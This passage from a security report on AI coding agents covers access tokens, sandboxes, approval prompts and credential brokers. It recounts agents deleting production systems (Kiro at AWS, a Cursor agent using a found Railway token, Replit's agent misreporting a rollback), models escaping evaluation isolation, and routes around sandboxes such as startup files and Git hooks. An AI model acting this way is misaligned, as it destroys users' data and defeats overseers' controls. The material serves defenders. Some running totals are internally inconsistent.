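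In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter is on by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions. The same release added an optional "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which hides text written by people who can't change the code from the model. This removes the untrustworthy input from the combination and would have hidden the planted issue. It also hides genuine bug reports from outsiders, which are the issues many public project owners want summarised.

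If a company ran one copy of the connector for several users, lockdown mode made its checks for all of them with the first user's credentials, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026).

Users can also now choose individual tools. Someone who only needs to read files and pull requests can turn on two tools instead of all 27 in the two groups that contain them. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also reduces the number of tools an attacker could use through an injected instruction. The token still keeps all its permissions, and a coding agent that can run commands may be able to read it from a settings file and use it to contact GitHub directly.

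Since January 2026, the connector has matched its tools to the token in different ways, as GitHub (2026) describes:

| Login | What the connector does |
|---|---|
| Classic token | Hides tools that need a scope the token lacks |
| Fine-grained token | Shows every tool; GitHub refuses requests that the token doesn't permit |
| OAuth login to the remote version | Asks for more scopes when a task needs them |

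An auditor therefore can't judge a fine-grained token's access by the length of its tool list. The token with the narrowest access may come with the longest list, while a classic token with the `repo` scope still gets all the tools that scope allows.

### Changes to the protocol

Under the protocol's July 2026 version, servers should name the scopes a request needs, and agent programs should request only those. If the server names none, the program requests every scope on the server's published list, so the access it requests depends on how carefully somebody wrote that list. A server must also reject tokens issued for a different server, which makes a stolen token less useful elsewhere.

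When a task needs more access, the program requests a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones. This saves the user from approving the same scope twice, but it also lets access build up. If Marta asks for a summary of issues on Monday and a code change on Tuesday, the token may still allow code changes when she asks for another summary on Wednesday. Scopes also may not distinguish between repositories.

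GitHub already has a credential that avoids both problems. A developer can register a program as a GitHub App, which can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories with named permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building on these tokens. They warn that a time limit reduces exposure but may not prevent harm, because an agent can disclose a private file in seconds. They would forbid any access whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

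## Production systems deleted by agents with no attacker involved

The leak in the GitHub demonstration began with a stranger's instruction, but agents have also destroyed live systems while doing ordinary work for their own users. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025, and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. In both cases the agent used valid permissions, so the receiving systems carried out its requests.

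### The AWS interruption of December 2025

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary of the story, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources the system ran on, and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

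TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper got its information from four unnamed people familiar with the matter. AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never made it public. One of the four said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and nobody had to review their changes.

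The same day, AWS confirmed to Reuters that an outage had affected a cost-management feature in December. In a published statement, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", not AI. In cloud services, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

| Point | Financial Times's account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no duration given |
| What stopped working | A system used by customers | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions |
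| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | The involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| Permissions | Those of an operator | Broader than expected, because of a misconfigured role |
| Review by a second person | Not required | Required for production access since the incident |
| A second outage | Yes, also involving an AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published the logs, the role's permissions or the internal report. The newspaper's sources may have seen all of them, but readers can't tell. Amazon has the records, but it also sells Kiro and, according to Gizmodo, has encouraged its staff to use it instead of rival products. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The public evidence therefore supports the newspaper's account reasonably well, and Amazon's own words support the claim that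 the permissions were wrong.

The remaining dispute is about the cause. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. A person or a simple script with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the role allowed deletion without requiring it, and if the newspaper is right, the agent chose to delete. Calling the agent's involvement a coincidence assumes that an engineer would have been just as likely to make that choice, and nothing Amazon has published shows this. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require error rates for both people and agents, which a single outage can't provide.

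An access audit would have flagged the same fault in either version of events. The auditor would have listed the role's permissions, seen that it could delete a live environment, and asked whether the task required that. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, so Kiro apparently acted with the engineer's authority, though the public accounts don't reveal which name AWS's logs recorded. If Kiro could have resolved the issue with a smaller repair, it didn't need permission to delete the environment. If the repair required rebuilding the environment, deletion was part of the task, and the auditor would have found that one engineer's agent could do it alone.

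A role that can't delete a live environment without a second person's approval covers both possibilities. Amazon's new peer review rule comes close to this. Kiro already asked for authorization before each action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But users can configure which actions it may take, so that protection depended on the engineer using Kiro.

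Amazon gave a similar explanation in a later dispute about outages of its online shop. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. An auditor would record that as a fault in the systems, whether a person or an AI tool made the error.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

Much more is public about the PocketOS deletion, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a Railway volume, which is a storage disk in the cloud. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on 25 April, the day after the deletion.

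The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for the Railway token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

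Railway agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. Railway treated the request like one from a command-line tool or an automated pipeline. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as "account-scoped", meaning it had all the access of the account that created it.

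### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes and that nothing warned him when he created it. He also claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full access. Abdelwahab disagrees, pointing out that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way through it produced the broadest kind.

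Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token that a user can create in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Project tokens work in only one environment, so two of them could have very different consequences:

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the live volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can do on Railway | Yes, and it did |
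| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment | No |
| Project token for production | The production environment | Probably |

The last row is probable rather than certain because the documentation limits a project token to an environment but mentions no limit on operations. Crane was therefore wrong that all the tokens were equally powerful, but his complaint about operations had some basis, because none of the three types is only for managing domain names. The workspace token would have been little better than the one he had, since Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access.

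An auditor can't reliably infer a token's scope from the purpose it was created for, so they have to check with the service. On Railway this takes one harmless request for the token owner's name and email address, which works with an account token but not with a workspace or project token. If the auditor had found Crane's token in that file and made this request, the reply would have shown that it was an account token. Checking what the token could access would then have led the auditor to the live volume.

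The agent acted as Crane because an account token belongs to the person who creates it. Its task required access to staging, not production, but it could do anything that Crane's Railway account could do.

The loss would not have happened if the machine had held no token that could delete the live volume. If the domain names belonged to staging, a project token would have been enough. They seem more likely to have belonged to production. In that case, a project token might still have been able to delete the volume, and the only safe course was to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's tool server for agents, which gives them short-lived access to chosen projects without leaving a token on the disk. His claim that its fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token on the same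 machine can ignore the tool server and contact Railway directly, as this one did.

### What happened to the backups

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he believed three months of data were gone. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of them. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was spending the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) also reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

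Railway recovered the data on Sunday, 26 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got it back within 30 minutes of finding out. The chief executive confirmed this. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Articles based only on Crane's first post overstate the permanent damage, although the outage and the days of manual work were real.

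The backups had looked lost because they depended on the volume. Customers can schedule backups of a Railway volume, but Railway's *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the old interface that the agent used also deleted the records of the backups, so they seemed unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps a second set of copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copies Railway used for PocketOS, but Crane couldn't restore either set himself.

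In August 2025, eight months before the incident, Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click (Railway, 2025). It applied to deletions made in the dashboard but not to requests from programs, which Railway carried out at once. After the incident, Railway extended the grace period to those requests and also delayed the deletion of the backups.

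The grace period would have helped PocketOS a lot, because Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less if an agent deleted a volume on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday. It also covers only the deletion of volumes, so an agent with the database's password could still delete every record and leave the volume in place.

### Why written instructions did not act as limits

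Crane reports that PocketOS's project settings contained explicit safety rules for the agent, and that Cursor supplied rules of its own. One of these forbade destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given.

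This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. A model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible apology regardless of what caused its earlier action. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what happened.

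Even if the explanation is accurate, it shows how little a written rule can guarantee. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, and the model had to recognise that the same caution applied. A rule against touching production might not have helped either, because an agent that believes it is working in staging can delete the live database without realising it is breaking the rule. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed, because Railway would have checked the token against the volume and refused the request.

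Written instructions make an agent less likely to take some actions, but they don't remove any operation on any resource from its effective authority. Crane himself concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway never received PocketOS's instructions, only a valid token and a volume ID.

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. SaaStr, the business that owned the database, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data with a rollback that the agent had told him wouldn't work.

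According to Replit, its agent now works on a development database, is blocked from modifying the production one, and for most apps reads live data only through a read-only copy. The agent's changes can still delete live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the structure of the live database to match the agent's changes in development, so removing a column in development can remove live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user to approve them.

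Limits built into an agent's own program are stronger than written instructions, but they depend on that program working properly. Cursor's "Plan Mode" is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, after an agent kept running commands when the user had told it to run nothing. A limit enforced by the hosting company would have held despite such a bug.

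Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type the name as easily as it sent the original request, and email works only if the agent can't read the mailbox. The agent on Marta's laptop can, so an emailed confirmation would add no real protection. A prompt on a separate device would be better.

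### Separate credentials for deletion and for backups

Backups protect data from an agent only if the agent can't destroy them too. Let $C$ be the set of all copies of the data, including the live one, and let $A$ be the agent's effective authority. At least one copy will survive anything the agent does if

$$\exists\, c \in C:\quad (\text{delete}, c) \notin A \ \text{ and } \ (\text{overwrite}, c) \notin A.$$

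Shortening the time a service keeps old copies counts as deleting them. As far as Crane could tell, PocketOS was left with only an old copy, because deleting the volume also deleted its recent backups. A surviving copy is less useful the older it is, and Crane stood to lose three months of bookings.

The first step is to store backups separately from the volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that does this, so a customer can restore the data after someone deletes the volume. But if one login can delete both the volume and the backup store, an agent with that login can still destroy the data and its backups. The backups need a different credential that the agent cannot reach.

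Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* shows how easily backups can end up alongside the database they protect. It tells customers to make their own copies of the database, because only copies stored offsite survive the deletion of the volume or project. In its worked example, however, the copies go into a storage bucket in the same project. An account token like Crane's can do whatever its owner can there, which presumably includes deleting the bucket. The guide also suggests that the program making the copies should remove old ones, so that program's key would need permission to delete. It mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative, which is the better choice for protection against an agent.

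A safer arrangement gives the backup program a key that can add copies but can't delete or replace them. The storage service can remove old copies on a schedule, and a person can change that schedule from an account that isn't logged in on any machine where an agent runs. Somebody also has to test the copies. Railway's guide recommends restoring one into a scratch database and recording how long the restore took and how old the copy was.

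Deletion rights on the live system need their own credential as well. Suppose Marta's employer removes the production account from the cloud login saved on her laptop. For the rare jobs that need it, she uses a second login that requires a code from her phone. The saved login still administers the account for experiments. The agent can no longer look up the database password, so the total is

$$2 + 2 + 80 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 93.$$

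This remedy lowers the excess only from 92 to 88, the smallest reduction so far, but the four pairs it removes are the ones that could have let the agent shut down the shop or erase its customers' records. Adding the narrow repository token would bring the total down to 15. The four pairs return whenever Marta signs in to the production account in the browser the agent can control.

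## Sandboxes in coding agents: limiting files and network

Marta can revoke some of the credentials on her laptop, but she still needs the ones for the other 39 repositories, the servers and her mail. A sandbox can keep the agent away from those credentials without removing them, because it restricts the agent's commands but not Marta's own programs.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

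Suppose the agent needs to run the shop's tests. With a sandbox, the agent program has the operating system start the tests under a set of restrictions. The operating system then checks every attempt to open a file or a network connection against those restrictions as well as the permissions of Marta's account. Any program that the tests start inherits the restrictions. Anthropic points out that this works whatever command the model runs, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

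Claude Code and Codex use mostly the same tools to sandbox commands. On a Mac, both use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a restricted view of the computer's files. Codex also uses seccomp on Linux to limit the requests a command can make to the kernel, the central part of the operating system.

Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Claude Code runs commands there without a sandbox, and Anthropic advises running it inside WSL2, a Linux system that works within Windows. OpenAI built its own sandbox, and Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the existing Windows tools didn't fit. One suits apps whose access needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any program a developer has. Another provides a disposable virtual machine, which would separate the agent from the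 user's actual files and tools.

OpenAI's first version could limit file writes but not network traffic. It ran commands under a restricted form of the user's identity and gave them false network settings so ordinary tools would fail to connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings. The Windows firewall could have enforced the block, but it could not distinguish the agent's commands from the user's while both ran under one account. Codex now creates two local accounts for its commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them.

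An administrator has to approve that setup. If a company's policies prevent it, Codex can fall back to the weaker version. OpenAI's *Windows* calls the two versions `elevated` and `unelevated`. An auditor should record which one a Windows laptop uses.

### File rules and their defaults

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Once both are running, their defaults are similar:

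| Default | Claude Code, once turned on | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Files that commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders |
| Network | No site until the user or an automatic check approves it; open if the user has bypassed permission checks | Off |
| If the sandbox can't enforce its rules | Runs commands without it if it can't start | On a Mac, refuses to run the command |

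The broad read access is deliberate, because development tools are scattered across the disk and a command that can't read them fails. Wiesen explains that Codex's sandbox is supposed to be able to read whatever the user can. On Windows, the new accounts can't read the user's folder by default, so Codex's setup program gives them permission.

A default sandbox therefore doesn't hide Marta's SSH key from the agent. In Claude Code, she can block commands from reading outside the working folder, or list particular files and environment variables to withhold. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials, so the second method protects only what she remembers to list. The built-in file tools still need their own permission rules.

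Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile that blocks reading everywhere except the workspace and the few system folders that common tools need. But if any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile. An auditor who finds a strict profile should therefore test whether it is in force.

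Claude Code and Codex also treat a project's Git folder differently. This folder holds the history of the code and can hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. An agent that could write a hook could make a command run later, outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks changes to the hooks and to Git's settings but lets the agent record changes to the code. Codex makes the whole folder read-only by default, so the agent needs approval to record a change.

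### Network rules

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty. When a command tries to reach a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user whether to allow it.

The user's other settings can undo the sandbox's limits. If Marta's agent were Claude Code and she had turned off its permission checks, the proxy would by default let commands connect to unlisted sites, and the agent could retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking her. Turning on the sandbox alone would then leave all 97 pairs within the agent's reach. She would also have to make the site list strict and disable the retry.

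Codex keeps the network off for commands unless the user enables it. In the default mode, it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Its web search is separate and normally uses an index of stored pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to instructions injected into live pages, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. For its own staff, OpenAI allows a list of expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

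Some tools don't work under these restrictions. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs and plain SSH can't connect even to an approved site, because they don't use the proxy. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work either. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. If the exempted command is a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script before running it. Each exemption therefore belongs on the access map, along with whatever the exempted program can reach.

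### Why file limits and network limits need each other

*Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of the sandbox, argues that neither file limits nor network limits are effective alone. Marta's laptop shows how much an agent can still access when only one of them is in place.

If she limits writing to the project folder but leaves reading and the network open, the agent can no longer change the rest of her home folder, which removes one pair. It can still read her token, SSH key and cloud login and use them over the network, so as many as 96 pairs remain.

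If she limits the network to the package registry but leaves her files open, the agent's commands can't contact her servers or cloud accounts. But the agent can still add a command to her terminal's startup file. That command will later run outside the sandbox with her network connection and all her logins, so all 97 pairs remain, with a short delay.

With both limits in place, the agent can't use the network to exploit what it reads or use a file to get around the network rules. For the same reason, Anthropic advises users who allow an extra folder, site or command to check that the exception doesn't undo a restriction of the other kind.

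### Process sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and separate computers

The sandboxes described so far are process sandboxes, which restrict programs running directly on the user's computer. A container gives programs their own set of files but uses the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the software that divides up that hardware.

| Isolation | What it shares with the user's machine | What can still expose the user's access |
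|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, the installed programs and any files the rules leave open | Broad reading access; exempted commands; tools outside the sandbox |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Credentials the user passes in; permission to control the container software |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and any folders the user connects | Credentials copied in; the laptop's network connection |
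| Separate computer | None of the machine, though perhaps the same network | Accounts the user signs in to |

Process sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Anthropic therefore describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares. Its comparison doesn't include a second physical computer, which also removes the shared hardware, but which someone has to buy and keep updated.

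Stronger isolation usually takes more work to set up. A process sandbox can use the tools and code already on the laptop, but with a container or a virtual machine, Marta has to install the shop's tools again and connect or copy the project folder. In return, she can isolate the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for an agent that works unattended.

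For wider coverage without a container, Anthropic also offers the software behind its sandbox as a separate program, still in preview, that can wrap all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and local tool servers. If the program's settings file is missing, it starts anyway with built-in limits, so a normal start doesn't prove that the user's own rules are in force.

An auditor also can't tell much from the type of isolation about what the user has put inside it. When OpenClaw moved to a second computer with all of Marta's logins, it kept 97 pairs. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines, such as virtual machines, along with limits on which sites they can reach and protection for credentials.

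### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent needs to use an account to deliver its work. One way to allow this is to put the credential inside the sandbox, where the agent and every program it runs can copy it. Another is to use a broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the credential and makes approved requests for the agent.

Anthropic uses a broker when Claude Code runs in its cloud service instead of on the user's computer. When the agent wants to send a change to GitHub, the steps are:

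1. Git, running inside the sandbox, sends the change to the broker with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The broker checks that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the change is going to the permitted branch.
3. If the request passes, the broker attaches the user's real GitHub token and sends the request on.

The agent never has the real token. An attacker who takes over the session can make any request the broker allows, but can't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

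A simpler design uses placeholders, as IMDA recommends for OpenClaw. In Claude Code's local sandbox, commands can receive a placeholder instead of a token, and the proxy inserts the real token in requests to chosen sites. The token is harder to steal, but the agent can still use it on all 40 of Marta's repositories. The proxy must also decrypt traffic to make the substitution, a feature that Anthropic describes as experimental. On a Mac, the sandbox can hide tokens in environment variables this way, but it blocks access to credential files instead.

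An auditor has to find out which requests a broker refuses. A broker that forwards every request is a confused deputy, because it uses Marta's authority for whoever controls the agent. The broker should check the operation and the repository as well as the site.

Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password needed only to download a private package, but not for a secret the agent needs later. The agent also works offline by default.

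If a broker attaches Marta's own token, GitHub still records the agent's changes as hers, and her employer would need the broker's log to tell which changes the agent made.

### Marta's laptop with a sandbox

Suppose Marta uses a process sandbox that covers all of the agent's tools. It can read and write the project folder, download packages from the registry and do nothing else. The temporary folder doesn't count, because it holds nothing of hers. The total is

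$$2 + 1 = 3.$$

None of the three pairs is excess, but the task needs five, and the agent now lacks the two for the shop's repository. It can still fix the test in the project folder, and Marta can then read the change and send it to the repository herself. For a single failing test, that is probably the best arrangement, because it takes her a minute and she doesn't have to give the agent a credential.

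If she wants the agent to deliver the fix, she might put her existing GitHub token in the sandbox and add GitHub to the permitted sites. The token opens 40 repositories, so the total jumps to

$$2 + 1 + 80 = 83.$$

With a broker that accepts requests for the shop's repository only, the total is

$$2 + 1 + 2 = 5.$$

| Arrangement | Pairs | Excess | Needed but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 97 | 92 | 0 |
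| Project folder and package downloads | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, plus the broad GitHub token | 83 | 78 | 0 |
| The same, with a broker for one repository | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 3 and 83 comes from a single credential. The same sandbox can therefore work very well or hardly at all, depending on which login its owner puts inside it. Even at 83, the sandbox still keeps the agent away from the servers, the cloud accounts and the customer database.

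A token limited to the shop's repository would also bring the total to 5. But with a broker, the agent can't copy the token, and GitHub doesn't have to be on the sandbox's list of permitted sites, because the agent only needs to contact the broker.

The total of 3 also depends on several settings. If Marta turned on Claude Code's sandbox, allowed network access only to the registry and prevented the agent from leaving the sandbox, its commands could still read the rest of her home folder, making the total 4. The extra pair includes her SSH key. Commands in the sandbox couldn't use the key because they couldn't reach the servers, but a program that can reach them could use it if she exempted that program from the sandbox.

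### What approval prompts catch

Many people rely on approval prompts instead of a sandbox. The best-known figures on how well this works come from Anthropic, which published them at different times and measured different things:

| Published | Figure | What Anthropic measured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox | Use by its own staff; no sample size given |
| March 2026 | 93% of prompts approved | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given |
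| August 2026 | 97% of prompts approved | Claude Code users; no sample size or period given |
| August 2026 | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands refused | 1,053 paid testers in a controlled study |

The 93% figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither approval rate measures how often people refuse a dangerous request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an August study in which a research company hired professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after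 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where none of their own code or customers were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to explain a change to its product. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

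Many permission prompts never appear. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either bypassed the checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 84% drop in prompts measures convenience, not safety. A developer who would have seen 100 prompts in a day would see about 16 with the sandbox. Fewer prompts might help people read the remaining ones properly, and the decline during the August sessions is consistent with that, but Anthropic didn't measure whether its staff caught more mistakes. The stronger argument for the sandbox is that its limits still apply when someone approves a bad command without reading it, as long as the command stays inside the sandbox.

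Prompts may work better when they are few and each concerns a real decision. Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison is rough, because a person may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous, but it shows that these users don't approve everything they see.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. In the August study, it blocked 89% of the planted commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the reviewing model missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had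 agreed to it.

Auto mode therefore did much better than the testers, and it doesn't get tired. But it still judges each action and can be wrong. The agent's effective authority stays the same, so Marta's map would have 97 pairs with auto mode and no sandbox, just as with approval prompts. Anthropic makes the same distinction and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Codex offers a similar automatic reviewer, which examines only requests that would otherwise need approval, such as those to leave the sandbox.

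For an auditor, approval prompts are best recorded as a note beside the access they cover.

### What gets through a sandbox

Data can leave through a permitted site, as the first Nx attack showed. If a sandbox allows all of GitHub, an agent may be able to send private code to somebody else's repository. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but doesn't normally look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use a permitted name to reach a site that isn't permitted. Permitting only a few narrow addresses and keeping private data out of the sandbox both reduce the risk.

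Even when a sandbox blocks an agent's commands from reaching any site, the agent normally still sends what it reads to the company that runs its model. If the shop's contracts forbid sharing certain files with an AI provider, Marta has to keep the agent from reading them.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic describes its own as "not a complete isolation boundary" and has had to correct some of its behaviour. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a setting in a project's files could let the agent retry commands outside the sandbox even after the user had turned off such retries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that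 hosts AI models. Updating the agent and the operating system promptly closes known flaws, and keeping valuable credentials out of the sandbox limits the damage from unknown ones.

OpenAI warns that the sandbox's limits may not apply when people or tools later run files that the agent changed. If the agent alters the shop's test script and Marta runs it from her own terminal, the script runs with all her access. The total of 3 therefore depends on her reading the changes first or running the project's code in a sandbox too.

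## Giving the agent its own account: Windows and Microsoft Entra

A process sandbox keeps an agent away from most of Marta's laptop, but the agent still runs under her account. If a broker attaches her token, GitHub also records the agent's work as hers. Her employer can change both by giving the agent its own accounts. A local Windows account determines which files the agent can open on the laptop. An account in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing company accounts, determines what the agent can do online and whose name appears in the records.

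### Separate accounts in Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts as part of Copilot Actions, an assistant that clicks and types in Windows apps for its user. Each agent account is a standard account, without administrator rights, and is separate from the user's. The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

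In June 2026 Microsoft extended this approach to other companies' agents with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that developers can use to confine an agent. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of confinement in the first preview. Process isolation, which GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses, restricts a program inside the user's session, much as the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex do. Session isolation runs the agent under a distinct account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. MXC became generally available in October, according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*. An auditor who learns that an agent uses MXC still has to find out which kind of isolation it uses, because process isolation leaves the agent in the user's session.

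Coding agents that stay in that session can get a tag instead of an account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* explains that Windows can mark the agent's processes and tokens, and that Entra will help distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The tag makes it clearer in the record who acted, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can open.

Holmwood read the source code of the MXC preview in June and traced a session from start to finish, in Holmwood (2026), *MXC Internals*:

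1. Windows creates a new agent account and chooses its name.
2. MXC shares the requested folders with that account.
3. Windows starts a session and runs the agent's program in it under the new account.
4. When the work ends, Windows stops the session and removes the account.

Ordinary Windows permissions then keep the agent out of the user's profile, settings and saved secrets, because those belong to a different account. Sharing a folder also shares everything inside it, so giving the agent the whole disk would undo most of this separation. The preview had a filter that dropped requests for the whole disk, but its developers called it an emergency measure and listed ways around it, such as reaching a folder through a link. Microsoft also warned at the time that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The general release came four months later, so the warning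 may be out of date, but an auditor should still test the account with marker files.

Microsoft says that, by default, a tool server in an agent session can't read the user's files or credentials or control the user's windows. It can connect to the internet, run programs in its own session, and read and write its own files. Agent accounts can also use apps installed for all users and open any folder that every account on the computer can open, such as a public folder where a colleague once saved a customer list.

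An agent needs permission to access the user's own files. In the Copilot preview, the user chooses "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", and that one choice covers the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. For tool servers, permission is set for the app that uses them, so if Marta approves file access for one server, every other server that the app uses gets it too.

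Under Microsoft's principles, an agent's owner is the person it acts for, and the agent must never have more rights than that person. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) explains that Windows attributes activity in an agent's session to the agent's account, and that administrators can review that activity with their usual event log tools. But if Windows removes the account after each run, the log will name an account that no longer exists, so the company needs a record of who started each run.

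A user can stop an agent by ending its session or denying it access to the folders. An administrator can turn off the whole feature in the Copilot preview. None of these steps cancels a token that the agent holds for an online service.

### Agent identities in Entra

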